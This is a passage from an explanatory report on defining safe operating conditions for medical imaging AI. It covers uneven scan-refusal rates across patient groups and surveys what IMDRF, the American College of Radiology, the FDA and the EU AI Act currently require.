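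A model may also refuse scans mainly from certain patients. If it refuses 30% of scans from the largest fifth of patients by body size, whose scans are noisier, and 5% from everyone else, the overall rate is only 10%. The larger patients might wait longer for a diagnosis even though the model is equally accurate for all patients whose scans it accepts. Testers should report refusal rates and waiting times for each group. If one group's refusal rate is high, the better solution may be a model with a wider envelope or a change in how the hospital scans those patients.

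### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Regulators and professional bodies already ask for several parts of an operating envelope, but none of the rules and documents below requires the envelope itself or a robustness range.

IMDRF comes closest to setting out how to find and enforce these conditions. It recommends that manufacturers specify acceptance criteria when they plan a device, use stress tests to find weaknesses, and tell users about the "operational bounds and limitations" they identify. Its suggested labelling includes input data requirements, test conditions and performance in subgroups. IMDRF uses "acceptable performance range" to mean a limit for monitoring models that change after release, not the gap between a best and a worst score. The text is a draft dated 7 April 2026, and IMDRF states that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

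In its draft, IMDRF cautions that simulated data may miss the complexity of real use and notes that countries differ in whether they accept such data. It advises manufacturers to document how they made the data and why the data suit the purpose. A manufacturer that bases an envelope on simulated doses should therefore expect to justify the simulation as well as the results.

The American College of Radiology says that practices using AI should agree on measures of acceptable performance before testing a model on local data, and adapt them to the relevant patients and types of examination. Practices should also record which patients and images to include or exclude, and monitor performance afterwards. These steps would work well with a defined set of conditions for safe use, but the College sets no numerical requirement and describes its practice parameters as educational tools, not inflexible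 rules.

In the United States, the FDA's main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026. It is labeled "Not for implementation" and its recommendations are non-binding, so it doesn't require manufacturers to report either figure. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

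FDA's final guidance on planned changes to a model, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that a manufacturer submits in advance. As Afdideh and colleagues explain, the manufacturer specifies which changes it may make and the criteria for making them, and needs no new submission for changes within an approved plan. A manufacturer might use such a plan to retrain a model for a new scanner, with an envelope as one of the criteria. This guidance is also non-binding.

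Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database collects reports of adverse events, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. A model could therefore drift outside the conditions in which it is safe to use in many hospitals without anyone filing a report.

In the European Union, manufacturers of high-risk medical AI must satisfy both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, manufacturers must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article doesn't prescribe a set of test conditions, a performance range or a lower confidence bound.

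These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, including medical devices. For now, a hospital that wants a performance range or an envelope has to ask the supplier for it or work it out in its own acceptance test.
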